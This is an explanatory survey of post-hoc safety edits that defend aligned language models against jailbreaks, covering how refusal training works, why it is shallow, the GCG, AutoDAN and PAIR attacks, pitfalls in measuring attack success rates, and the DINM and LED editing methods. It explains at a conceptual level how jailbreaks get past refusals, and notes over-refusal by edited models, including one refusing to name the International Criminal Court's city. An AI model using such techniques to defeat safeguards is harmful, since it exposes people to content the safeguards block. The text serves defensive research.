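# Post-hoc safety edits as defences against jailbreak attacks on aligned language models

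## What is a post-hoc safety edit, and what is it meant to stop?

A post-hoc safety edit is a change to a language model after its main training, meant to make it safer. The edit may alter a small part of the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets), act on the model's internal computations, or add a component around the model, such as a filter. The models discussed here are aligned, meaning that their developers have already trained them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. That training works most of the time, but it fails on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Since 2023 researchers have had programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, and much of the work on post-hoc edits is meant to defend against those programs.

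### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts out as a base model, pre-trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This task does not require it to refuse any request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of them, while the aligned version gave no harmful answers.

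Language models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of this process at Meta. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Other developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback for the second stage. Meta's team included borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in both stages to keep the model from refusing too much. The model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than the one with 70 billion to become comparably safe.

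OpenAI has since moved away from plain refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this training teaches a model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, gave out hazardous technical detail when the request was worded neutrally and refused the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, the company multiplied each answer's helpfulness by its safety to set the reward, so a partial, harmless answer could receive a higher reward than a flat refusal. Research on post-hoc edits mostly uses models trained the older way and treats refusal as the goal.

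### Why refusal fails on unusual prompts

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for why jailbreaks work, at a time when people mostly wrote them by hand and shared them online. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing an implausible continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often understand a request written in a form unlike any of its refusal examples. Their attacks based on these ideas got past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests in a set taken from the developers' own safety tests. Meta found a milder case of the same mismatch in Llama 3. Safety learned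 in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so the team had to collect safety data for each one.

A later explanation concerns the point in the answer where the training takes hold. A model writes one token at a time, each conditional on the request $q$ and on what it has already written, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

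Qi and colleagues compared these next-token probabilities in aligned and base models over the course of harmful answers and found that they differed sharply for the first few tokens but little after that. The aligned Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1 per cent of the harmful instructions. Starting the base model's answers with a refusal phrase was enough to make it look aligned, cutting its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Conversely, starting the aligned models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful one raised the share of harmful completions from near zero to over 50 per cent.

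Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they suggest two causes. Human annotators do not write examples in which an answer begins to comply and then refuses. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised. Their measurements come from two families of small models and are limited evidence on their own, but *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern as a theorem. It shows that, under its assumptions, the usual kinds of fine-tuning mainly change the early tokens and leave later ones close to the base model. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

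### The parts of a transformer

Nearly everything that follows happens inside a transformer, the design that modern language models share. For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector is called the residual stream, because each layer adds its results to the vector and passes the sum on. Every layer makes two such additions, one from attention ($a$) and one from a block called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron ($m$):

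$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + a, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + m$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. It divides the work among attention heads, 32 per layer in this model, each with its own weights and its own pattern of tokens to draw on. The MLP works on one token position at a time. It expands the vector, in Llama 3 8B to 14,336 numbers, and then compresses it back to the original width. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, write the two steps as

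$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad v = W_{\text{down}}\,k$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after attention, rescaled, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, is the down-projection. Many researchers read the MLP as a kind of memory in which the pattern $k$ is a key and the output $v$ is the value stored under it. Since the step from $k$ to $v$ is linear, someone who knows which key a harmful phrase produces, and which value would lead to a refusal, can solve an equation for the change the matrix needs. In Llama 3 8B one such matrix holds about 59 million numbers, so rewriting two of them touches roughly 1.5 per cent of the model.

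A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given prompt, show more exactly what safety training does. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their post-trained versions. A simple classifier could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the base models' activations, and post-training brought no systematic improvement. In all 18 pairs, however, the MLPs pushed the residual stream more strongly towards refusal words on harmful prompts after post-training. This push also shifted to later layers, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23 per cent of it before post-training and 64 per cent after. So the base model already has the information that a request is harmful, and safety training mostly builds the link from that information to a refusal.

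A jailbreak can then work by hiding the harm or by breaking the link between harmfulness and refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both kinds of failure in Llama 3.1 8B. A handwritten persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while an attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both signals. With most of these attacks, the harmfulness signal returned strongly once the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to lead to a refusal. The two studies disagree about prompts from PAIR, an automated attack. Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness signal suppressed and the refusal signal active, while Weng and colleagues found traces of harmfulness and a weak push towards refusal. The results may differ because the studies measured different things in different ways. Either way, an edit that fixes one weakness may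 leave another in place.

### Automated attacks and what the attacker can see

Most tests of post-hoc edits use the same three automated attacks, all from 2023. GCG, by Zou and colleagues, searches for a suffix that makes the model comply with a harmful request. It guides the search with the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. The search typically aims for a compliant opening to the reply, where shallow alignment is weakest. AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, runs a genetic search over readable prompts, repeatedly varying them and keeping the most effective. Because these prompts look like ordinary text, they get past filters that catch gibberish. PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target model's replies.

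These attacks need different kinds of access. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and activations, which anyone can do by downloading a model with open weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. Wei and colleagues assumed black-box access through a chat window, where the attacker cannot change the developer's standing instructions. GCG needs white-box access to compute gradients, while PAIR needs only black-box access. An attack developed with white-box access can also work on models the attacker can only query. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on open models and then used them against commercial models in this way.

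Defence papers differ in the attacker they assume. Chua and colleagues aim to resist black-box attacks and exclude attackers who can alter the weights, whereas many other papers, including *EVA*, also test against GCG, a white-box attack. Someone who holds the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, since a little further training can remove the refusals altogether. White-box tests on open models are therefore best read as a hard test of the edit rather than a realistic picture of what an attacker with the same access would do.

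### Three families of edit

A weight edit is a lasting change to a small, chosen part of the model's parameters. For example, *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the down-projection matrices in layers 7 and 8 of Llama 2 7B so that certain harmful words lead towards a refusal. The edited model runs exactly as before, at the same speed.

A representation intervention acts on the model's activations. The simplest example is steering, in which the operator adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector points along the refusal direction, the direction in which activations for refused and answered requests differ on average. Other methods train the model to produce activations with a desired structure. Chua and colleagues do this in HARC, tying the harmfulness and refusal signals together so that either should trigger a refusal. Such training also changes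 the weights, so the distinction between these methods and weight edits isn't sharp and depends on what the training aims to change.

An added safeguard runs outside the model and leaves the model unchanged. One example is Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that Meta released with Llama 3. It checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and flags content that breaks safety rules.

Other papers classify defences differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them by the stage at which they act, from training to the checking of finished answers, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts them by whether they protect the prompt, the model or the whole system. Sorting defences by where the change sits is useful because it shows who can undo them. A filter protects a service that the model's owner runs, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the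 filter. A weight edit is included in copies downloaded after the edit, but it doesn't change copies that people downloaded before.

Instead of editing a model, developers can fully retrain it, repeating the safety training with the new jailbreaks in the data. Developers do retrain, and OpenAI's change of method for GPT-5 shows that retraining can change a model much more than an edit can. But retraining is slow. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) notes that it requires human annotation and repeated training, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) adds that the updates never end, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Developers must also rebalance harmful answers against needless refusals in each round, and Meta's team needed many experiments to set that balance.

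Editing is fast. EVA, the successor to DELMAN, took 0.4 hours on a single graphics processor when Wang and colleagues timed it on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. The other defences they ran took between 0.6 and 6.2 hours, but the differences would hardly matter to a company with a data centre. The case for editing rests more on how little it needs. DELMAN needed 200 harmful requests, one stock refusal sentence, and GPT-4 to pick out the harmful words. In a case study on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues also applied edits for different kinds of harm one after another, and the earlier edits kept working. Editing would therefore suit a developer who has built a product on somebody else's open model, has neither the data nor the staff to realign it, and needs to respond to a new jailbreak.

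### What the defender is trying to achieve

The defender wants refusals on harmful prompts and no change anywhere else. *EVA* states this as a constrained problem. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $q$ a harmful request, $u$ a harmless prompt and $\delta$ whatever the attacker adds to the request or changes in it. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer most likely:

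$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; P_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{harm}} \mid q;\, \delta)$$

The defender looks for new weights $\theta^*$ that make a safe answer as likely as possible, on average over a collection of such prompts, while the model's outputs $f$ on harmless prompts stay close to the original:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\theta}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q;\, \delta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\theta^*}(u) \approx f_{\theta_0}(u)$$

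The other families of edit have the same double aim, but use a steering vector or a filter instead of new weights. Without the constraint, a model could be made safe simply by having it refuse everything. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning already leans towards this. It blocks over 95 per cent of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but also makes models refuse harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal.

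In practice designers usually replace the constraint with a penalty, and minimise a sum such as

$$-\log P_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$. It is zero when the edited and original models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger $\lambda$ penalises changes to harmless answers more heavily. DELMAN applies the penalty to neutral questions asking what a harmful word means, because an edit tied to that word is likely to damage the answers to them. In HARC, Chua and colleagues give their version of the term the largest weight of the four in their training objective, because they regard general capability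 as what fine-tuning damages most easily.

This formula does not fully capture real protection. The penalty covers only the harmless prompts that the designer thought to include. The safe answer is often the same stock sentence for every request, and there is some evidence that uniform refusals are fragile. In a case study of one very small model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that repetitive refusal openings were associated with refusals that were easier to remove by tampering with activations. The largest gap is that the formula averages over jailbreaks the defender already has, whereas a real attacker can choose $\delta$ after the edit, against the edited weights. An edit can therefore block every jailbreak in the defender's collection and still leave others that a new search could find.

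## How is the success of an attack measured?

Papers on safety edits usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For DELMAN, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{I}(f(q))$$

where $Q$ is the set of harmful requests, $f(q)$ is the model's answer to the attacked version of request $q$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This leaves a lot open. The tester still has to choose the requests, the attack, the number of attempts, the way the model picks its words, and the judge that decides what counts as harmful. Any of these choices can move the rate by tens of percentage points while the model stays the same.

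Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a version that includes the attempts and the judge:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

$y_{it}$ is the model's answer to request $i$ on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge. A request counts as a success if at least one of up to $K$ answers passes $J$. The ASR is the share of requests, not attempts, that succeed, so an attack that fails on 99 of 100 attempts at every request can still have an ASR of 100 per cent.

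### The requests

Most tests draw on collections of harmful requests from 2023 and 2024. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench along with the GCG attack. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, sorts its requests by type of harm, and StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, is best known for its scoring rules. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to identify models that refuse too much.

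These collections overlap. JailbreakBench took 18 per cent of its requests from AdvBench and 27 per cent from HarmBench and a related competition. Wang and colleagues built DELMAN's edits from HarmBench and treated the other collections as unseen, but some of those test requests may not have been entirely new. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so researchers often use a subset of 50 requests.

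Some requests labelled harmful are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of ten requests about political activities, and clearly would not for two. Answers to harmless requests still count as successful attacks and so raise the ASR.

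The size of the collection limits what a low rate can prove. Suppose an edited model withstands an attack on all of 100 independent requests. If the true success rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

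A defence that blocks an attack on all 100 test requests could still have a true attack success rate of almost 3 per cent. With 50 requests, the upper bound is 5.8 per cent. These bounds are optimistic because nobody draws benchmark requests at random and near-duplicates add little information. They also apply only to the attack tested, and a stronger attack could succeed much more often.

Small differences in success rate are equally hard to interpret. In JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 3 of 100 requests against Llama 2 7B, and on none when Chao and colleagues reused its prompts with a safeguard called SmoothLLM added. If two equally resistant systems had three successful attacks between them on 100 requests each, all three would be against the first system by chance about one time in eight.

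### Attempts and sampling

More attempts mean more chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. Two testers could therefore run the same attack on the same model and correctly report success rates of 1 per cent per attempt and 63 per cent over 100 attempts.

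Real attempts aren't independent, however. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, so the chance of success can rise during the search. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1 per cent might mean that every request succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, the ASR stays at 1 per cent however many times the attacker tries. If the attacker repeats attempts without learning from them, an average chance of 1 per cent produces an ASR of at most 63 per cent after a hundred tries.

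The effect of repeating a prompt also depends on how the model samples its answers. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. Chao and colleagues chose this setting for JailbreakBench to make results reproducible, but people who run a model themselves often leave the temperature at a higher default.

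Nguyen and colleagues put 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, using the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half succeeded at least once according to the strictest of their three judges, and 42 per cent did according to a rough check by hand. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing if the user repeats the request.

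The same effect can spoil comparisons between attacks. An earlier paper had reported an ASR of 89 per cent on Llama 2 13B for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, against 31 per cent for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89 per cent came from the best of 392 answers per request and the 31 per cent from a single answer. They then sampled 50 answers at a high temperature to each of the 160 unmodified requests mentioned above, and reached an ASR of 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on that model, with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83 per cent is a poor measure of danger, but it does show that much of a jailbreak's apparent strength can come from repetition.

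Giving attacks the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because attacks use their attempts differently. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack which repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for one based on fictional scenarios. When they limited both attacks to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 per cent and the fictional scenarios' rose to 66 per cent. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers alone may not explain the reversal.

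### Judges and their errors

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success. Other judges are trained classifiers or general language models given written instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers, 100 of which were responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on a balanced sample of 100 of these answers.

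| Judge | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | Chao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | Chao and colleagues |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | Chao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | Chao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | Chao and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | Chao and colleagues |
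| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | Eiras and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | Eiras and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | Eiras and colleagues |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | Eiras and colleagues |

False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, which is where a successful edit should put it. Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one answer per request, the expected reported rate is

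$$R = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2 per cent, and the judge catches 85 per cent of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, the measured ASR is $0.85 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.066$, or 6.6 per cent. About three quarters of the measured successes are harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged.

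Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$ and recover the 2 per cent, but a small error in the assumed rates changes the result substantially. If the tester assumes that the judge flags 5 per cent of harmless answers, the corrected figure is 3.2 per cent when the true rate is 6 per cent and 0.8 per cent when it is 4. Repeated attempts make false alarms worse, because a single one is enough to count a request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 independent answers per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would report successes on 39.5 per cent of requests when there were none.

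The error rates also depend on how the answers are presented. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same answers in the style of a story. The HarmBench classifier then missed 36 per cent of the harmful ones, up from 12 per cent, although the human labels stayed the same. When they surrounded the harmful answers with harmless text, WildGuard, the most accurate judge in their main test, missed all of them.

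A safety edit can change the style of a model's answers as well as their content, so a judge may make different kinds of mistakes before and after the edit. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true attack success rate (ASR) of 50 per cent and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. The judge reports an ASR of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A comparison before and after an edit could be wrong in the same way, and the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the error.

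*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most critical study of judges so far. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four models, mostly under attack, and found that four common judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample. In one comparison, an attack that draws many varied samples looked strongest at first, but it came out weakest after the study multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of answers flagged as harmful that really were.

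The verdict is probably too harsh for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the many plain refusals that judges get right. It also meant the study could not measure how many harmful answers the flagging judge had missed, and multiplying by precision does not correct for them. In the worked example above, that multiplication would turn 6.6 per cent into 1.7 per cent rather than 2 per cent.

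Other studies also find judges unreliable. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports ASRs that differ by about 30 per cent between two judges on the same models, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language models used as judges can give contradictory judgements when they repeat a task. Human labels are better but not perfect. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently labelled 700 answers and agreed on 93.43 per cent. A difference of a few points between two defences is therefore within the range of expert disagreement.

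### Incoherent, partial and truncated answers

Judges also disagree because researchers have not settled what counts as a success. Depending on the paper, a jailbreak succeeds if the model does not explicitly refuse, if it makes a real attempt to answer, or if it provides what the request asked for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce some published attack success rates, and in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* they give the lack of a settled definition as one reason.

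The loosest of these tests counts incoherent answers as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and used three judges to count its successes on three models. The success rate was 96.0 per cent according to the list of refusal phrases, 62.7 per cent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent according to a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The same problem could make an edit look worse than it is if the model now produces gibberish where it used to refuse.

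Partial answers need a threshold. StrongREJECT's rules ask whether the model refused ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful when $z$ is above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either scale would make it a success. Maple and colleagues separately rate whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, since an answer can contain both a condemnation of the act and instructions for it. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were stricter, and counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if it was partial or the information was wrong. This is a sensible way to measure whether the model refused, but it overstates how much an attacker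 would gain from instructions that don't work.

Cutting answers short can raise or lower the measured ASR. JailbreakBench stops answers at 150 tokens by default, which may cut off later harmful detail or a refusal that would have followed a compliant opening. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured ASRs fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors explain this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Comparisons between an edited model and its original should at least use the same length limit.

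### Static, regenerated and defence-aware tests

When ASR is used to judge a safety edit, it also matters whether the attacker can respond to the edit. A static test reuses existing jailbreaks, usually ones found against the unedited model. A regenerated test runs a general-purpose attack such as GCG afresh against the edited model, so the search uses the edited weights $\theta^*$ instead of the original $\theta_0$. A defence-aware test also redesigns the search using knowledge of how the defence works. For instance, if an edit reacts to certain words, the search can favour prompts without them.

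A perfect regenerated search would always do at least as well as a static test, because it could choose the old jailbreaks too. Real searches are far from perfect, and a short run of a weak attack can find fewer working jailbreaks than an old collection contains. Static tests remain common because they take little compute and are easy to repeat. Chao and colleagues used one for the defences in JailbreakBench, but warned that it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR.

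Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a regenerated test isn't enough either. They assume, as computer security has long done, that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. Using attacks tuned to each defence, they got past 12 published defences, most with an ASR above 90 per cent. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the judge had not counted failed attacks as successes. They also distinguish black-box access that reveals the probabilities of possible next tokens from access that reveals only the finished text. An ASR measured with one kind of access is a poor guide to how often an attacker with more access would succeed.

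Nasr and colleagues focus on the strongest attack, whereas many papers average over several. On Llama 2 7B in JailbreakBench, PAIR and a popular handwritten jailbreak succeeded on no requests, GCG on 3 per cent, and a random search that uses the model's token probabilities on 90 per cent. The average, 23 per cent, is not close to the rate for any single attack, and an attacker who knew of the random search would use it.

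Averages over models can also mislead. Maple and colleagues ran prepared attacks on eight open models and found that the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. The rate rose by about 21 points in the three smaller models but fell in three of the larger ones, possibly because those models detected the style of a jailbreak.

The success rate of the best single attack can understate the worst case, because an attacker may try several attacks and different ones may work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the success rate of the most successful version of an attack with the share of requests on which at least one tested version worked. Across two families of attack and three models, that share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher.

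## How does retraining a few chosen layers make a model refuse?

The simplest kind of weight edit is ordinary fine-tuning confined to a few layers. The designer pairs harmful requests with refusals, then adjusts only the weights in the chosen layers to make those refusals more likely. Changing fewer weights should do less damage to ordinary answers and may take less data. Choosing the layers is difficult. Some designers retrain those that seem to produce harmful answers, and others retrain those that seem to recognise harmful requests.

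### DINM: one layer and one example

The idea comes from knowledge editing, a line of research on changing single facts in a trained model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, applied it to safety with a method called DINM. It needs one jailbreak prompt, one unsafe answer to it and one safe answer. DINM runs both answers through the model and picks the layer after which their activations differ most, which the paper calls the toxic layer:

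$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \big\| h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \big\|_2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Every layer adds to this vector, so differences tend to build up with depth. The rule therefore probably favours late layers, regardless of their role in producing harm.

DINM then tunes only the down-projection matrix in that layer's MLP. The loss rewards the safe answer and includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question. DINM also adds a fixed sentence to the end of every user prompt, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

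Wang and colleagues tested the method on SafeEdit, a benchmark they built. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, and the team combined them with 48 jailbreak templates that they found on websites and in papers or wrote themselves. A classifier with about 97 per cent accuracy labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Each edit used a single example, a question paired with a jailbreak. The main score averages the share of safe answers over four cases: the same question without a jailbreak, the same question with a different jailbreak, a different question with the same jailbreak, and a different question with a different jailbreak. Editing raised this score from 43.51 to 86.74 per cent on Llama 2 7B and from 47.30 to 96.84 per cent on Mistral 7B. The templates were fixed in advance, so this was a static test.

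The added sentence accounted for about half of the improvement. On an average that includes the example used for the edit, the sentence alone raised the share of safe answers from about 44 to 65 per cent on Llama 2 and from 46 to 72 per cent on Mistral. The full method reached 89 and 97 per cent. When Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but tuned a random layer, they got 80 per cent on Llama 2 and 68 per cent on Mistral. On Llama 2, tuning a random layer gave about two thirds of the gain that tuning added in the full method. On Mistral, it was worse than no tuning, which is fair evidence that the choice of layer mattered there.

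The edit made both models less fluent and prone to repetition, and it lowered Mistral's score on trivia questions from 51.24 to 47.53. Some edited models refused to name the city where the International Criminal Court sits, with the explanation that they had no opinions.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that DINM partly erases the source of harmful answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only routes activations around it. Their evidence is that the toxicity of the tuned weights, as measured by a probe, fell by 2.72 per cent after the edit. That is a small change to explain a rise of about 50 points in safe answers.

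### LED: retraining the early layers

LED, the method introduced in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), retrains earlier layers so that the later ones receive activations that lead to a refusal. It does not edit the apparently toxic layers, because Zhao, Li and colleagues argue that nobody can find and erase all the harmful knowledge in a model.

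LED begins by looking for safety layers, the layers a model needs in order to refuse harmful requests. It gives the model a harmful request with no jailbreak and removes consecutive layers, up to half the model at a time. Each time a shortened model gives a harmful answer, every removed layer gets a point. LED counts the layers with the most points across all requests as the safety layers. Zhao and colleagues tried this on four models with 100 AdvBench requests each, and early layers got most of the points. For the edits, they used layers 2 to 6 in Mistral 7B and layers 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B.

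This count is rough. Zhao and colleagues note that some early layers are also needed to understand the prompt, so removing them can turn the answer into nonsense. GPT-4 judged the answers, and some of its verdicts look wrong. When asked how to siphon petrol, one shortened model suggested filling the tank at a petrol station, which GPT-4 counted as harmful.

LED next chooses the later layers whose output it wants to change. It gives the unedited model 500 jailbreak prompts and decodes the activations after each layer as if that layer were the last, using the model's own output layer. This gives a value for every possible next token. The toxic score of layer $l$ compares the value of the harmful token that the full model goes on to write, $t_{\text{toxic}}$, with the highest value of any token at that layer:

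$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(v_l)}$$

In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the full model writes "Sure". The layer's score is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. A score of 1 would mean that the harmful token is already the layer's most probable token. Layers with an average score above 0.5 become targets. In both models, Zhao and colleagues used the last three layers, 29 to 31.

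The algorithm in the paper's appendix instead divides the highest value of any refusal token by the highest value of any token, and targets layers where this ratio is below 0.5. In the same example the ratio is $0.6/0.6 = 1$, so the appendix's rule excludes a layer that the main text's rule targets. Anyone who reimplements LED has to choose between the two rules.

The tuning itself uses 200 harmful requests from a 2023 competition, without jailbreaks, each paired with a safe answer. For each target layer $t$, LED computes the loss

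$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P_f(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t)$$

where $X_{\text{harm}}$ is the request, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ the safe answer and $h_t$ the activations after layer $t$. The loss is small when those activations decode to the safe answer. LED uses it to update the safety layers and three middle layers, 13 to 15, which Zhao and colleagues added to involve more of the network in the defence. The target layers keep their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would apply such a loss only to the model's final output, whereas LED also asks for a refusal at layers 29 and 30.

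Zhao and colleagues tested LED against GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to vary handwritten jailbreaks, and DeepInception places requests inside nested fictional stories. The average ASR fell from 97.0 to 11.3 per cent on Mistral and from 20.8 to 0.4 per cent on Llama 2. When they fine-tuned Mistral on the same data with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the average ASR was still 47.6 per cent. LED only slightly lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, from 7.26 to 7.08 on Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 on Llama 2.

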